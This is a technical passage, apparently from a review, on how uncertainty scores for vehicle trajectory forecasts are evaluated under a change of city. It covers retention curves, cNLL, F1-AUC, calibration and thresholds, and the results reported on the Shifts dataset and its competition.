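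This can reverse a comparison between methods. On a standard image test, Traub and colleagues found that dropping favoured a method with lower accuracy and worse ranking than its rival. The result was decided by a few confident mistakes on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. The equivalent in traffic data would be a tracking error in the recorded future path, which makes a good forecast look badly wrong.

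Papers also need to state smaller choices. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which tests language models, drops rejected answers, keeps tied ones in their original order and assigns perfect quality to the empty set. It calls the result the "prediction rejection ratio", although the earlier papers on that ratio replaced rejected predictions in their curves instead of dropping them.

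### Which error the curve should use

A retention curve needs one error per forecast, and the choice of error measure can change how good an uncertainty score appears. At a T-junction, a forecaster may correctly predict both a left and a right turn as possible. Its minADE is small whichever way the car goes, so a high uncertainty score looks like a false alarm. But its probability-weighted ADE is large, because one of the candidates is always wrong, so the same score looks justified. Measures of data uncertainty therefore tend to do better when the curve uses the weighted error.

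Malinin and colleagues report the weighted ADE but criticise it. The metric adds up the candidates' errors separately, so a forecaster can minimise its expected score by putting every candidate on the same path, the one with the smallest expected distance to the truth. They argue that at a T-junction this path could run straight ahead, between the two real options.

In their one-coordinate numerical example, the true position is near 10 or near −10 with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 1 around each. One forecaster puts one candidate at 10 and one at −10, and another puts both at 0.

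| | Candidates at 10 and −10 | Both candidates at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted error printed in the paper | 201.5 | 101.5 |
| Expected squared distance | 201 | 101 |
| Expected plain distance | 10.4 | 10.0 |

The printed figures fit squared distance, with a small difference that probably comes from random sampling. ADE uses plain distance, under which the middle path's advantage is only 4%. If one option is more likely than the other, the middle path may have no advantage under plain distance. With probabilities of 60% and 40% and no noise, the expected error is 10 for the middle path, 9.6 for showing both options with the right probabilities, and 8 for putting both candidates on the more likely option. The weighted ADE then favours a forecaster that omits the less likely turn. With three equally likely destinations at the corners of an equilateral triangle, however, a path to the centre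 has a lower expected error than showing all three. The criticism is therefore sound, but the printed example greatly exaggerates the reward for averaging.

Malinin and colleagues propose the corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL) instead. It treats each predicted position as the centre of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m in each direction. After the constant terms cancel, the value for one forecast is

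cNLL = −ln [p₁ exp(−S₁/2) + … + p_K exp(−S_K/2)]

where p is a candidate's probability and S is the sum of its squared distances from the truth over all time steps. The minimum is zero, for a single candidate that matches the true path exactly. In the example with one coordinate, cNLL is about 1.2 with a candidate at each position and 50.5 with both at 0, so it strongly favours showing both options.

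The left-turning car from the first worked example shows why. The left-turn candidate was off by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, so S = 0.25 + 1 + 2.25 = 3.5. The other two candidates were so far off that they add almost nothing to the sum over candidates. The left turn had a probability of 0.3, so cNLL is −ln 0.3 + 3.5/2 = 2.95. If the forecaster had left out the left turn and given "straight on" a probability of 0.9, cNLL would rise to 125.6, while the weighted ADE would rise only from 5.3 m to 7.1 m.

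The squared distances also make cNLL very sensitive to large errors. Shifts has 25 future time steps, so a single candidate that is 1 m off throughout has a cNLL of 12.5, and one that is 4 m off has 200. A few very poor forecasts can therefore dominate a retention curve that uses cNLL. Wiederer and colleagues object to the fixed standard deviation because it means cNLL doesn't reward a forecaster for predicting a narrow spread on an empty road and a wide one at a junction. They trained a separate version of their model with a fixed spread just to report this metric.

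### F1 retention

Retention curves can say little about ranking when most errors are of similar size. Malinin and colleagues therefore add a test that sorts forecasts into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A forecast is acceptable if its error is at or below a fixed limit, and the score should predict which ones are. At each point on the curve, the tester treats the kept forecasts as predicted to be acceptable and computes:

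- precision, the share of kept forecasts that are acceptable
- recall, the share of acceptable forecasts that are kept
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With an error limit of 1 m, three of the five forecasts in the example are acceptable. If the score ranks them perfectly and the tester keeps four, precision is 3/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.86. If the tester keeps only the three acceptable forecasts, F1 is 1. The area under the F1 curve, F1-AUC, is 0.71 for perfect ranking and 0.26 for reversed ranking. A higher F1-AUC is better, unlike for R-AUC.

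F1-AUC has a serious flaw for comparisons between cities. Traub and colleagues show that its best possible value depends on the share a of acceptable forecasts:

best F1-AUC = 2a × [1 + ln((1 + 1/a) / 4)]

This value peaks when about 56% of forecasts are acceptable and falls as that share rises further. Suppose an uncertainty score ranks forecasts perfectly in both the home city and a new city, but 90% of forecasts are acceptable in the home city and only 60% in the new one. F1-AUC would rise from 0.65 to 0.71, so the results would look better in the new city even though the forecasts there are worse and the ranking is equally good.

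Shifts also reports F1 at 95% retention, which corresponds to a vehicle that rejects the most uncertain 5% of forecasts. Because the uncertainty estimates only determine which 5% are rejected, this figure depends mostly on how many of all the forecasts are acceptable.

### Rank correlation and ROC-AUC

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the scores with the order of the errors. It is easy to compute and needs no error limit, but it treats every swap of neighbours alike, whatever the difference in metres. Suppose one score swaps the forecasts with errors of 2 m and 6 m, and another swaps those with errors of 0.5 m and 1 m:

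| Mistake in the ranking | Rank correlation | Normalised retention score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m and 2 m swapped | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 1 m and 0.5 m swapped | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The first mistake is much more dangerous, but rank correlation rates it slightly better because two of the small errors are tied. Pearson correlation, the other common choice, takes distances into account. However, it measures how well a straight line fits, so taking the logarithm of the score changes the correlation even though every ranking stays the same.

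ROC-AUC for shift detection uses only the uncertainty scores, not the forecast errors. Each target case is paired with each source case, and ROC-AUC is the share of pairs in which the target case has the higher score, with ties counting as half. For example, if the scores are 2, 4 and 6 in the source city and 3, 7 and 9 in the new city, the new city's score is higher in seven of the nine pairs, so ROC-AUC is 78%.

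The same formula can measure ranking if the tester compares poor forecasts with good ones instead of target cases with source cases. Shao and colleagues used it this way for their junctions, while De Vita and colleagues used it to detect unfamiliar motion. Papers may report either result as "AUROC", so a reader has to check which cases count as positive.

A low ROC-AUC for shift detection isn't necessarily a fault, because the scores should overlap if the forecaster handles both cities equally well.

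### Calibration error

Ranking tests use only the order of the scores. Calibration tests check their size. For prediction regions, such as conformal ones, the tester compares the stated probability with the actual coverage:

| Stated probability | Share inside at home | Share inside in new city |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 35% |
| 80% | 79% | 62% |
| 95% | 94% | 80% |
| Average absolute difference | 1.3 points | 16 points |

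The last row gives one common form of calibration error. Reports should include the sign of the difference, which shows whether the regions are too small or too large. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) does this by taking the share of true positions within one standard deviation of the forecast and subtracting the ideal share, which is 39% in two dimensions. A positive difference means that the forecaster is underconfident.

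For a score that predicts the error in metres, the tester can group forecasts with similar scores and compare the average predicted and actual errors in each group. For scores without a natural unit, such as feature density or mutual information, the tester needs to check whether a given score goes with the same average error in the new city as in the home city. In the invented case, a score of 3 went with an error of 3 m in the home city and 6 m in the new one, a change that ranking tests miss.

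Good calibration doesn't imply good ranking, since even conformal circles of constant size can have the right coverage.

### Setting a threshold at home and counting what it misses

A vehicle has to act on a score, which requires a threshold above which it slows down or asks for help. A company entering a new city can only set this threshold on data from home, so a realistic test does the same:

1. Define a poor forecast before looking at the results, for example one whose minFDE is above 2 m.
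2. Choose the threshold on home recordings that neither the forecaster nor the score was trained on, for example so that it flags 5% of forecasts.
3. Apply the same threshold in the new city without adjusting it.
4. Count the forecasts in each of four groups: good or poor, flagged or not.

Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, use these four groups to train a forecaster. The dangerous group contains the poor forecasts that the vehicle trusts. Here is an invented result for 1,000 forecasts in each city:

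| | Home | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Poor forecasts | 80 | 200 |
| Poor and flagged | 40 | 60 |
| Good but flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Poor and missed | 40 | 140 |
| Share of poor forecasts missed | 50% | 70% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 80% | 86% |

The threshold misses 3.5 times as many poor forecasts in the new city, partly because there are more of them and partly because it misses a larger share. Judging by the last row alone, the threshold would seem to work better in the new city, because flags are more likely to be correct where poor forecasts are more common.

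Kose and colleagues summarise the four groups by the share of forecasts that are either good and trusted or poor and flagged. Here that share is 95% at home and 85% in the new city, but a score that never flagged anything would reach 92% and 80%. The measure also treats a missed poor forecast and a false alarm as equally bad, although the first can lead to a collision and the second usually causes only a delay. Evaluations should therefore separately report the number of missed poor forecasts and their errors in metres, since missing an error of 15 m is more serious than missing one of 2.1 m.

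R-AUC, F1-AUC and F1 at 95% retention can't replace this count because they rank forecasts only against others in the same test data. A 95% retention rate always flags 5% of the forecasts in the new city, but in practice a fixed threshold could flag 1% or 30%.

If the threshold misses too many poor forecasts in the new city, the tester can lower it using that city's data until it again catches half of them, then count the false alarms. If there are still only a few, the score still ranks forecasts well but its level has shifted, and a new threshold based on local recordings can correct for that. If there are hundreds, the score no longer separates poor forecasts from good ones well enough for any threshold to work.

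## The Shifts vehicle motion track: design and first results

In Shifts, Malinin and colleagues applied these measures to real traffic. They trained forecasters in Moscow, tested them in other cities, and scored their uncertainty as well as their accuracy. In 2023, Wiederer and colleagues still described Shifts as the only dataset available for testing both shift detection and uncertainty estimation in trajectory prediction.

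Yandex, whose cars recorded the data, had encountered the problem early. Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge at NeurIPS 2021*, which announced a competition based on the dataset, reports that heavy snow fell the night before the company's first self-driving car demonstration. The cars had never driven in snow, but they coped. The competition also had tracks for weather forecasting and machine translation. According to the timetable in Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge*, the organisers withheld the true evaluation trajectories until 30 November 2021, after the winners were final.

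### What a scene contains

Each of the 600,000 scenes contains 5 s of history and 5 s to predict, with five positions per second, so a forecast has 25 steps. The data include each vehicle's position, velocity, acceleration and orientation, but the orientation does not distinguish front from back. The map gives road boundaries, crosswalks, the state of the traffic lights, and lanes with their direction, priority and speed limit.

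A forecaster has to predict the motion of every vehicle visible at the present moment, not just one focal agent. For each vehicle, it outputs up to five candidate trajectories with probabilities and one uncertainty score for the whole forecast. Only vehicles that stay in view for all 25 future steps count towards the results. The training set has about 5.6 million such vehicles, an average of 14.5 per scene.

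In the full pool of evaluation scenes, Malinin and colleagues label about 434,000 vehicles as stationary and 475,000 as moving in some direction. The labels can overlap, but close to half of all forecasts probably concern parked or waiting cars, which are easy to predict.

Malinin and colleagues write that they favoured scenes in which Yandex's own forecaster had made mistakes and places where its cars drove less often, which contradicts Wilson and colleagues' comparison. The scenes are therefore not a random sample of Yandex's driving.

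### Moscow for training, other cities for testing

Malinin and colleagues define one standard partition by city and precipitation:

| Set | Cities | Precipitation | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Moscow | None | 388,406 |
| Development, unshifted | Moscow | None | 27,036 |
| Development, shifted | Skolkovo, Modiin, Innopolis | None, rain or snow | 9,569 |
| Evaluation, unshifted | Moscow | None | 26,865 |
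| Evaluation, shifted | Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor | None, rain, sleet or snow | 9,939 |

A developer can use the shifted development set to choose a method and then test that method on two cities that were not used to choose it. Two thirds of the shifted evaluation scenes come from Ann Arbor, Michigan, and one third from Tel Aviv.

Streets could still have snow on them in scenes labelled "no precipitation", and some in the training set probably did, since at least 45% of its scenes date from winter. The training set also includes at least 60,000 night scenes, because the published counts allow at most 328,000 in daylight or twilight. Yandex Research's announcement nevertheless describes it as daytime data. Season and time of day are therefore not a controlled part of the shift, although the competition page lists both among the changes that models should withstand.

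The shifted scenes make up 27% of the evaluation set but only about 20% of the forecasts, so results for the combined set mostly reflect performance in Moscow. The 20% share follows from the published averages. One baseline has a mean error of 57.75 in Moscow, 95.00 in the other cities and 65.20 overall, and 0.8 × 57.75 + 0.2 × 95.00 = 65.20. Scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor evidently contain about two thirds as many scored vehicles as scenes from Moscow.

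### Robust Imitative Planning, step by step

The baseline adapts Robust Imitative Planning, a method for choosing an automated vehicle's own path from *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020). The method trains several models on recordings of expert driving. Each model rates a proposed path by how likely an expert would be to drive it, and the planner picks the path with the highest average rating or the highest minimum rating. If one overconfident model gives a dangerous path a high rating, the planner will usually still reject it because the other models rate it poorly.

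Malinin and colleagues use the same idea to predict other vehicles. With five models, it works as follows:

1. Each model draws ten trajectories for the vehicle, which gives 50.
2. Every model computes the log-likelihood of all 50, including those that the other models proposed. A high value means that the model considers the trajectory plausible.
3. The five values for each trajectory are averaged into one score.
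4. The five trajectories with the highest scores become the candidates.
5. The mean of their five scores, with its sign reversed, is the uncertainty score.
6. A softmax turns the five scores into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each and divides by the sum.

The fifth step has to come before the sixth because the softmax makes the five numbers add up to 1. Their mean would then always be 0.2, and every forecast would get the same uncertainty. A footnote in the paper could lead someone reimplementing the method to make this mistake, because it describes the fifth step using the symbol for the final probabilities.

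In symbols, with K models and five candidates y₁ to y₅ in a scene x, the uncertainty score is

U = −(1/5) × Σ_d (1/K) × Σ_k ln q_k(y_d | x)

where q_k is the probability density that model k gives to a candidate.

This differs from the score that Filos and colleagues used to detect unfamiliar scenes, which was the variance of the log-likelihoods between models. The difference matters when models disagree. Here are two invented trajectories, each rated by three models:

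| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Uncertainty from the mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | −3 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Models disagree | −1 | −1 | −7 | 3 | 8 |

The averaged score is the same in both rows. It mixes data and model uncertainty, and the result does not show how much of each it contains.

The averaged score also depends heavily on how wide a spread the models predict. A trajectory has 25 steps with two coordinates each, so doubling the predicted standard deviation for all 50 coordinates would lower the log-likelihood at the centre of a model's forecast by 50 × ln 2, or about 35. A model that predicts equally narrow spreads in Moscow and Tel Aviv will therefore give similar scores in both, no matter how inaccurate its forecasts in Tel Aviv are.

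Malinin and colleagues tried the method with two kinds of model: a simple behavioural-cloning network, which learns to imitate recorded trajectories step by step, and the Deep Imitative Model, which uses a more flexible decoder called an autoregressive flow. Both take in a picture of the scene from above, 128 m on each side and centred on the vehicle to be predicted. Even in 2021 it was easy to imagine better forecasters, because this picture leaves out useful information. It shows the map and the state of the traffic at the present moment only, so the baselines seem to make no use of the 5 s of history. It also ends 64 m from the vehicle, while a car driving at 15 m/s covers 75 m in 5 s.

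### Errors rise by about a quarter to a third

Every version of the baseline was less accurate in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor than in Moscow. The table gives minADE over up to five candidates, and cNLL, the likelihood-based error that penalises large misses heavily.

| Forecaster | minADE, Moscow | minADE, unseen cities | Increase | cNLL, Moscow | cNLL, unseen cities | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
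| Behavioural cloning, one model | 0.829 m | 1.084 m | 31% | 60.2 | 98.8 | 64% |
| Behavioural cloning, five models | 0.777 m | 1.014 m | 31% | 57.8 | 95.0 | 65% |
| Deep Imitative Model, one model | 0.759 m | 0.942 m | 24% | 50.5 | 76.0 | 50% |
| Deep Imitative Model, five models | 0.728 m | 0.918 m | 26% | 51.2 | 78.9 | 54% |

Using five models instead of one makes the behavioural-cloning forecaster about 6% more accurate in both places, so the relative gap between them stays the same. cNLL rises more sharply than minADE, which suggests that the unseen cities add some very poor forecasts as well as a general loss of accuracy, although cNLL would rise faster anyway because it squares the distances.

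The development cities are a milder test. In these cities, minADE rises by 16% for the five behavioural-cloning models, from 0.765 m to 0.887 m, and by 9% for the five imitative models. More than half of the shifted development scenes come from Innopolis and almost a quarter from Skolkovo, both in Russia. The loss of accuracy on this set is roughly half the loss in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, so a team that judged its forecaster by this set would have underestimated the loss in those two cities.

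The imitative models have lower minADE and cNLL, but behavioural cloning does better when each candidate's error is weighted by its probability. In the unseen cities, the probability-weighted ADE is 1.30 m for the five behavioural-cloning models and 1.75 m for the five imitative ones. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the imitative models spread their candidates more widely. This makes it more likely that one candidate is close to the true trajectory, but adds needless variety when a car is obviously going straight on.

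### The scores rank forecasts fairly well

R-AUC measures the error that remains as the most uncertain forecasts are replaced by the truth. On the combined evaluation set, with cNLL as the error, it is lower for behavioural cloning even though the imitative models have lower errors. Since random ranking gives half the average error, the published figures also show how much each uncertainty score improves on chance:

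| Forecaster | Average cNLL | R-AUC, random ranking | R-AUC, actual | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, one model | 67.93 | 33.97 | 12.91 | 62% |
| Behavioural cloning, five models | 65.20 | 32.60 | 10.57 | 68% |
| Deep Imitative Model, one model | 55.60 | 27.80 | 14.32 | 48% |
| Deep Imitative Model, five models | 56.73 | 28.37 | 15.16 | 47% |

The reduction understates the normalised score, which would also need the area for a perfect ranking.

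Malinin and colleagues conclude that behavioural cloning gives more informative uncertainty scores, and the last column supports this. Going from one behavioural cloning model to five lowers R-AUC by 18% but average error by only 4%, so most of the gain comes from better ranking. The same change makes R-AUC 6% worse for the imitative models, but that result depends on the choice of error. With the probability-weighted ADE, five imitative models have an R-AUC of 0.411 m against 0.458 m for one, so ensembling helps both designs. A few very large misses may make the imitative ensemble look worse under cNLL.

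These reductions are less impressive than they seem because of the parked cars. If 48% of vehicles are stationary and have no forecast error, a score that only ranked moving vehicles ahead of stationary ones for rejection would reduce R-AUC by 48%, about as much as the imitative models' scores do. The behavioural cloning scores must do more than this, but measuring how much more would require a test on moving vehicles alone.

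The paper's main results give R-AUC only for Moscow and the other cities together. An appendix separates them, which makes it possible to check whether the ranking survives the move. For the ensembles of five:

| | Moscow: R-AUC | Moscow: reduction | Unseen cities: R-AUC | Unseen cities: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 9.20 | 68% | 16.85 | 65% |
| Deep Imitative Model | 13.37 | 48% | 22.68 | 42% |

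R-AUC rises by 83% for behavioural cloning, mostly because the errors are larger. The uncertainty scores improve on random ranking nearly as much in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor as in Moscow. Within the new cities, a high score still means that the forecast is likely to be poor.

F1-AUC improves slightly for the five behavioural-cloning models, from 65.0% in Moscow to 65.6% in the unseen cities, even though the forecasts got worse. This is the flaw that Traub and colleagues describe. Here a forecast is acceptable if its cNLL is at most 25, which for a single candidate corresponds to an error of about 1.4 m throughout the forecast.

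### The scores barely differ between Moscow and the new cities

The uncertainty scores barely distinguish forecasts in the new cities from those in Moscow. ROC-AUC for shift detection is the chance that a random forecast from the new cities has a higher score than one from Moscow, so guessing would give 50%. It is 52.1% for the five behavioural-cloning models and 50.9% for the five imitative ones. Including single models and the development cities, the main results range from 49.2% to 52.8%. The appendix adds versions with three models, with dropout and with a different way of combining scores, and their results range from 46.7% to 54.5%.

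If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both places, a ROC-AUC of 52.1% means that the average score rises by only 0.07 standard deviations. The same forecaster's minADE rises by 31%. A threshold chosen in Moscow would probably flag about the same share of forecasts in Tel Aviv, and the forecasts it didn't flag would have larger errors on average. ROC-AUC alone can't confirm this, because a small group of very high scores in the new cities would hardly change it. Malinin and colleagues do not report average scores or the share of forecasts above a fixed threshold, either of which would show whether this is the case.

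The result is also less poor than it looks next to 100%, because errors in Moscow and the new cities overlap a great deal, and even an ideal uncertainty score, equal to the forecast error, would fall well short of 100%. If errors in both places followed an exponential distribution, with a mean 31% higher in the new cities, a random error from the new cities would exceed one from Moscow in 1.31 / (1 + 1.31) = 57% of pairs. The ideal score might therefore reach a ROC-AUC of only 57%, and the baseline's 52% would then be too low by five points rather than almost fifty. Computing the ROC-AUC of the true errors would take a few lines of code and would give a fairer reference value for every uncertainty score on Shifts.

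The combined R-AUC could not have revealed the problem. Suppose errors are again exponential, and a fifth of the forecasts come from cities where the mean error is 65% higher, as it is for cNLL. An uncertainty score that ranks all forecasts perfectly then has an R-AUC only 2% lower than one that ranks them perfectly within each place but ignores the difference between places. Other differences between forecasters would hide such a small gap.

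### Is data uncertainty hiding the change of city?

Malinin and colleagues tentatively suggest an explanation: data uncertainty may be large in all cases. A driver's next move is hard to predict in Moscow too. If, for example, this made the scores vary between vehicles with a standard deviation of 20, and an unfamiliar city added 1 to each score, ROC-AUC would be only 51.4%. The differences between vehicles would hide the real increase in model uncertainty.

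They did not test this. The obvious test would be to examine disagreement between the models separately, as the original method does. For each method, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes in which a simulated car crashed, and examined the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. The variance between models was a useful warning, but the negative log-likelihood from a single imitative model was not. The score in Shifts is closer to that negative log-likelihood. In the Shifts weather track, disagreement between models also detected unfamiliar conditions better than total uncertainty did.

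Two other results make it less certain that the type of score is the problem. One version of the baseline subtracts the standard deviation between models from their average rating, so that disagreement raises the uncertainty. For ensembles of five separately trained models, ROC-AUC was still between 51% and 52%. This is a weak test because the score still includes the average rating. In the translation track, a negative log-likelihood averaged over five candidate translations separated Reddit posts from news text with a ROC-AUC of 80%. The same kind of score can evidently work when the shift is obvious in the input, as slang and misspellings are.

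The five models may also share their overconfidence, a known risk when ensemble members train on the same data. In that case, the variance between models should hardly rise in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. If data uncertainty is instead hiding extra model uncertainty, the variance should be clearly higher there. The log-likelihoods that the method already computes are enough to check this, without new training.

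Whichever is right, the shift can be partly detected from the data that a vehicle has at the time. De Vita and colleagues later reached a ROC-AUC of 71.0% on Shifts using only the observed past. High data uncertainty may therefore explain why this particular score misses the new conditions, but it doesn't make them undetectable.

### What the partition leaves open

City and weather change together, so the results cannot show how much of the loss belongs to each. The published scene counts do put a limit on the role of weather. Of the 50,000 scenes in the full evaluation pool, 5,726 have rain, sleet or snow, and 3,669 of those are from Moscow:

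| | No precipitation | Rain, sleet or snow |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 26,865 | 3,669 (unused) |
| Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor | At least 7,882 | At most 2,057 |

At most 21% of the shifted evaluation scenes have precipitation. If these scenes alone caused the rise in minADE from 0.777 m to 1.014 m, their average would have to be at least 1.9 m, about two and a half times the error in Moscow, assuming they contain as many vehicles as the others. An error that large is possible in heavy snow but unlikely as an average over all scenes with precipitation, so the change of city probably accounts for much of the loss. Running the same forecasters on the unused Moscow scenes would isolate the effect of the weather, and running them on the scenes without precipitation from the other two cities would isolate the effect of the city.

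The results also combine Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, so they do not show whether the cities differed. It would not be surprising if accuracy fell much more in one city than in the other, or if the uncertainty scores rose in one and fell in the other.

There is also no native model, meaning one trained in the target city, to compare against. The 31% loss is measured against accuracy on the source data, so it includes any difference in how hard the traffic is to predict. The search for scenes where Yandex's forecaster had failed could have made that difference larger in some cities than in others. Native models for Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv would allow a better comparison, and they could be trained on scenes that are in the original training pool but left out of the partition. There are 19,349 such scenes from Ann Arbor and 5,276 from Tel Aviv, which together should contain well over 100,000 vehicles.

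The "true" trajectories come from the software on board Yandex's cars, which combines detections from lidar, radar and cameras. Malinin and colleagues removed scenes with system failures or physically impossible motion, but smaller tracking errors remain in both the input and the "true" trajectories. If snow or rain makes tracking noisier, the measured forecast error rises even when the forecast is just as good. An uncertainty score would then look too low, although the forecaster had made no extra error. The rule that a vehicle must stay in view for all 25 steps has the opposite effect, because bad weather probably causes more gaps in the tracks. The evaluation may therefore leave out some of the vehicles for which a warning would have been most useful.

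## Later methods tested on Shifts

Since 2021, researchers have tried to improve on the Shifts baselines either by training a score to track the forecast error or by detecting scenes that differ from the Moscow training data. The map already shows when a vehicle is in Tel Aviv, so a shift detector helps the planner only if the scenes it flags are the ones with poor forecasts.

### The 2021 competition entries

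The competition ranked entries by R-AUC, with cNLL as the error. Postnikov, Gamayunov and Ferrer (2021) won with the forecaster described in *Transformer based trajectory prediction*. It represents the scene as an image and processes it with a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. The forecaster outputs five candidate trajectories and an uncertainty score, which is its prediction of the forecast's error, measured as negative log-likelihood.

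Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021) took second place with the method in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*, although they trained on only half of the data. Their forecaster represents lanes, crosswalks and tracks as a graph instead of an image. A separate network computes the uncertainty with a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), whose variance grows as a scene's features get further from those of the training scenes. The team used this variance to rank errors, although it measures how unfamiliar a scene is.

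*3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge* (Tseng, Lin and colleagues, 2021) kept the baseline's ensemble method but replaced its image network and added displacement errors to the training loss. Yandex Research also lists HOME, a forecaster by Thomas Gilles and others, as a notable unranked solution. According to Wiederer and colleagues, HOME's uncertainty score comes from a heatmap of the vehicle's possible positions.

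The table gives results for the full evaluation set, including those of two later methods. Dashes mark unpublished values.

| Method | Mean cNLL | R-AUC with cNLL | Mean weighted ADE | R-AUC with weighted ADE | ROC-AUC for shift detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, five behavioural-cloning models | 65.20 | 10.57 | 1.08 m | 0.258 m | 52.1% |
| Tseng and colleagues (third) | 61.86 | 8.64 | 1.02 m | – | – |
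| HOME (unranked) | 24.63 | 3.45 | – | – | – |
| Pustynnikov and Eremeev (second) | 15.60 | 2.62 | 1.33 m | 0.327 m | 54.0% |
| Postnikov and colleagues (first) | 15.68 | 2.57 | 1.85 m | 0.455 m | 53.1% |
| Wiederer and colleagues, fixed spread | 11.95 | 2.21 | – | – | 59.3% |
| Wiederer and colleagues, predicted spread | – | – | 1.07 m | 0.232 m | 56.8% |
| De Vita and colleagues | – | – | – | – | 71.0% |

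The winning entry has two R-AUC values, 2.57 and 0.455, because the two columns use different error measures. Both are calculated by the Shifts convention, which replaces rejected forecasts with the true trajectories.

### Better forecasts, similar ranking

Almost all of the progress in the competition came from more accurate forecasts rather than better uncertainty estimates. The winner's R-AUC is 76% lower than the baseline's, and its mean cNLL is also 76% lower. Compared with a random ranking of the same forecasts, the winner's uncertainty score reduces R-AUC by 67% and the baseline's by 68%. The other entries' scores reduce it by 66% to 72%.

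The scores could have improved more than these percentages show. When a forecaster makes fewer very large errors, a good ranking has less error to remove, so 67% may be harder to reach with the winner's forecasts than with the baseline's. The R-AUC of a perfect ranking would show how much harder, but the teams do not report it.

The two leading teams trained their forecasters on essentially the same error that the competition used for ranking. This probably explains much of their advantage in cNLL, but it also made them look worse when the error is weighted ADE. By that measure, the baseline's R-AUC of 0.258 m is better than both of theirs, and the winner's is the worst of the four published values. The winner's closest candidate has a minADE of 0.53 m, against 0.82 m for the baseline's, but the winner's other candidates are often far from the true path and still receive substantial probability.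 The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the winner's uncertainty score, which was trained to predict a likelihood rather than a distance.

When error is measured by weighted ADE, the scores of the two leading entries reduce R-AUC by 51% compared with random ranking. A score that only separated parked cars from moving ones could reduce it by 48%, if the parked cars had no forecast error. It is therefore unclear how well the entries' scores rank the moving vehicles, which matter most for planning.

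Pustynnikov and Eremeev conclude that their model can detect unfamiliar examples, citing a plot in which its uncertainty rises with cNLL on the development data. The plot shows that uncertainty rises with error, but not that it detects shift. Wiederer and colleagues later cited the model's leaderboard ROC-AUC for shift detection, which was only 54.0%.

### A training loss that aligns confidence with error

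Kose and colleagues changed how the baseline forecasters train. Their error-aligned loss penalises confident forecasts that are poor and unconfident forecasts that are good. Simply counting such cases would not work, because a small change to the network usually moves no forecast from one group to another, which gives training no direction to follow. Each forecast therefore contributes a weight that changes smoothly with its error and confidence:

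- good and confident: (1 − tanh a) × c
- good and unconfident: (1 − tanh a) × (1 − c)
- poor and confident: tanh a × c
- poor and unconfident: tanh a × (1 − c)

Here a is half the forecast's ADE in metres, and tanh a rises from 0 towards 1 as the error grows. The confidence c is the log-likelihood that the model gives its forecast, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A forecast counts as poor if its ADE is above 1.6 m and as confident if c is above 0.6. The loss is

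L = −ln [(good and confident + poor and unconfident) / sum of all four groups]

Suppose one forecast is off by 0.4 m and another by 4 m, and the model gives both a confidence of 0.9. The good forecast contributes 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the first group, and the poor one contributes 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.87 to the third. The loss is −ln(0.72 / 1.59) = 0.79. If the model lowers its confidence in the poor forecast to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.66. If it lowers that confidence to 0.2, the poor forecast moves to the fourth group and the loss is zero.

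The example also shows a weakness of the loss, which reached zero although the second forecast was still off by 4 m. This seems to have harmed accuracy in the first version that Kose and colleagues tried. Weighted ADE rose from 1.48 m to 1.88 m for behavioural cloning and from 1.47 m to 1.70 m for the Deep Imitative Model. These are increases of 27% and 15%, although they describe the errors as slightly higher. Tripling the weight of the good and confident group solved the problem, and their main results use this version.

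With this loss, weighted ADE fell slightly, to 1.46 m and 1.40 m. R-AUC fell from 0.416 m to 0.330 m for behavioural cloning and from 0.411 m to 0.323 m for the imitative model. Unlike in the competition, most of this gain came from the ranking. The reduction in R-AUC compared with random ranking grew from 44% to about 55% for both designs, and the Pearson correlation between uncertainty and error rose from 0.48 to about 0.57. The loss also helped a single behavioural-cloning model more than adding two further models, which gave an R-AUC of 0.384 m. Combining the loss with the ensemble gave 0.308 m.

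The evidence on new cities is mixed. The imitative model's R-AUC fell by 22% in Moscow and by 19% in the shifted data, so most of the benefit carried over. But the behavioural-cloning score's ROC-AUC for detecting forecasts with errors above 1.6 m rose from 76% to 81% in Moscow and only from 82% to 83% elsewhere.

These results do not belong in the table above because the averages imply that about 12% of the forecasts were shifted, which matches the development set and not the evaluation set. The behavioural-cloning baseline was also unusually weak. Malinin and colleagues report an R-AUC of 0.268 m for the same design on the development set, better than the 0.330 m that Kose and colleagues reached with their loss. This may be because Kose and colleagues, by their description, gave the model true past positions as the input to each new step during training. Malinin and colleagues found that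 feeding the model its own predictions worked much better. The loss clearly improves a weak forecaster, but its benefit for a strong one is unknown. Kose and colleagues also did not test whether the loss makes the scores better at detecting a change of city.

### One score for error and another for shift

Wiederer and colleagues use their Gaussian mixture to detect shift and their error-predicting network to rank forecasts. Their forecaster, a version of HiVT, is much more accurate than the baselines. Its minADE is 0.39 m in Moscow and 0.47 m in the unfamiliar cities, Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Even the higher figure is below the baselines' minADE in Moscow.

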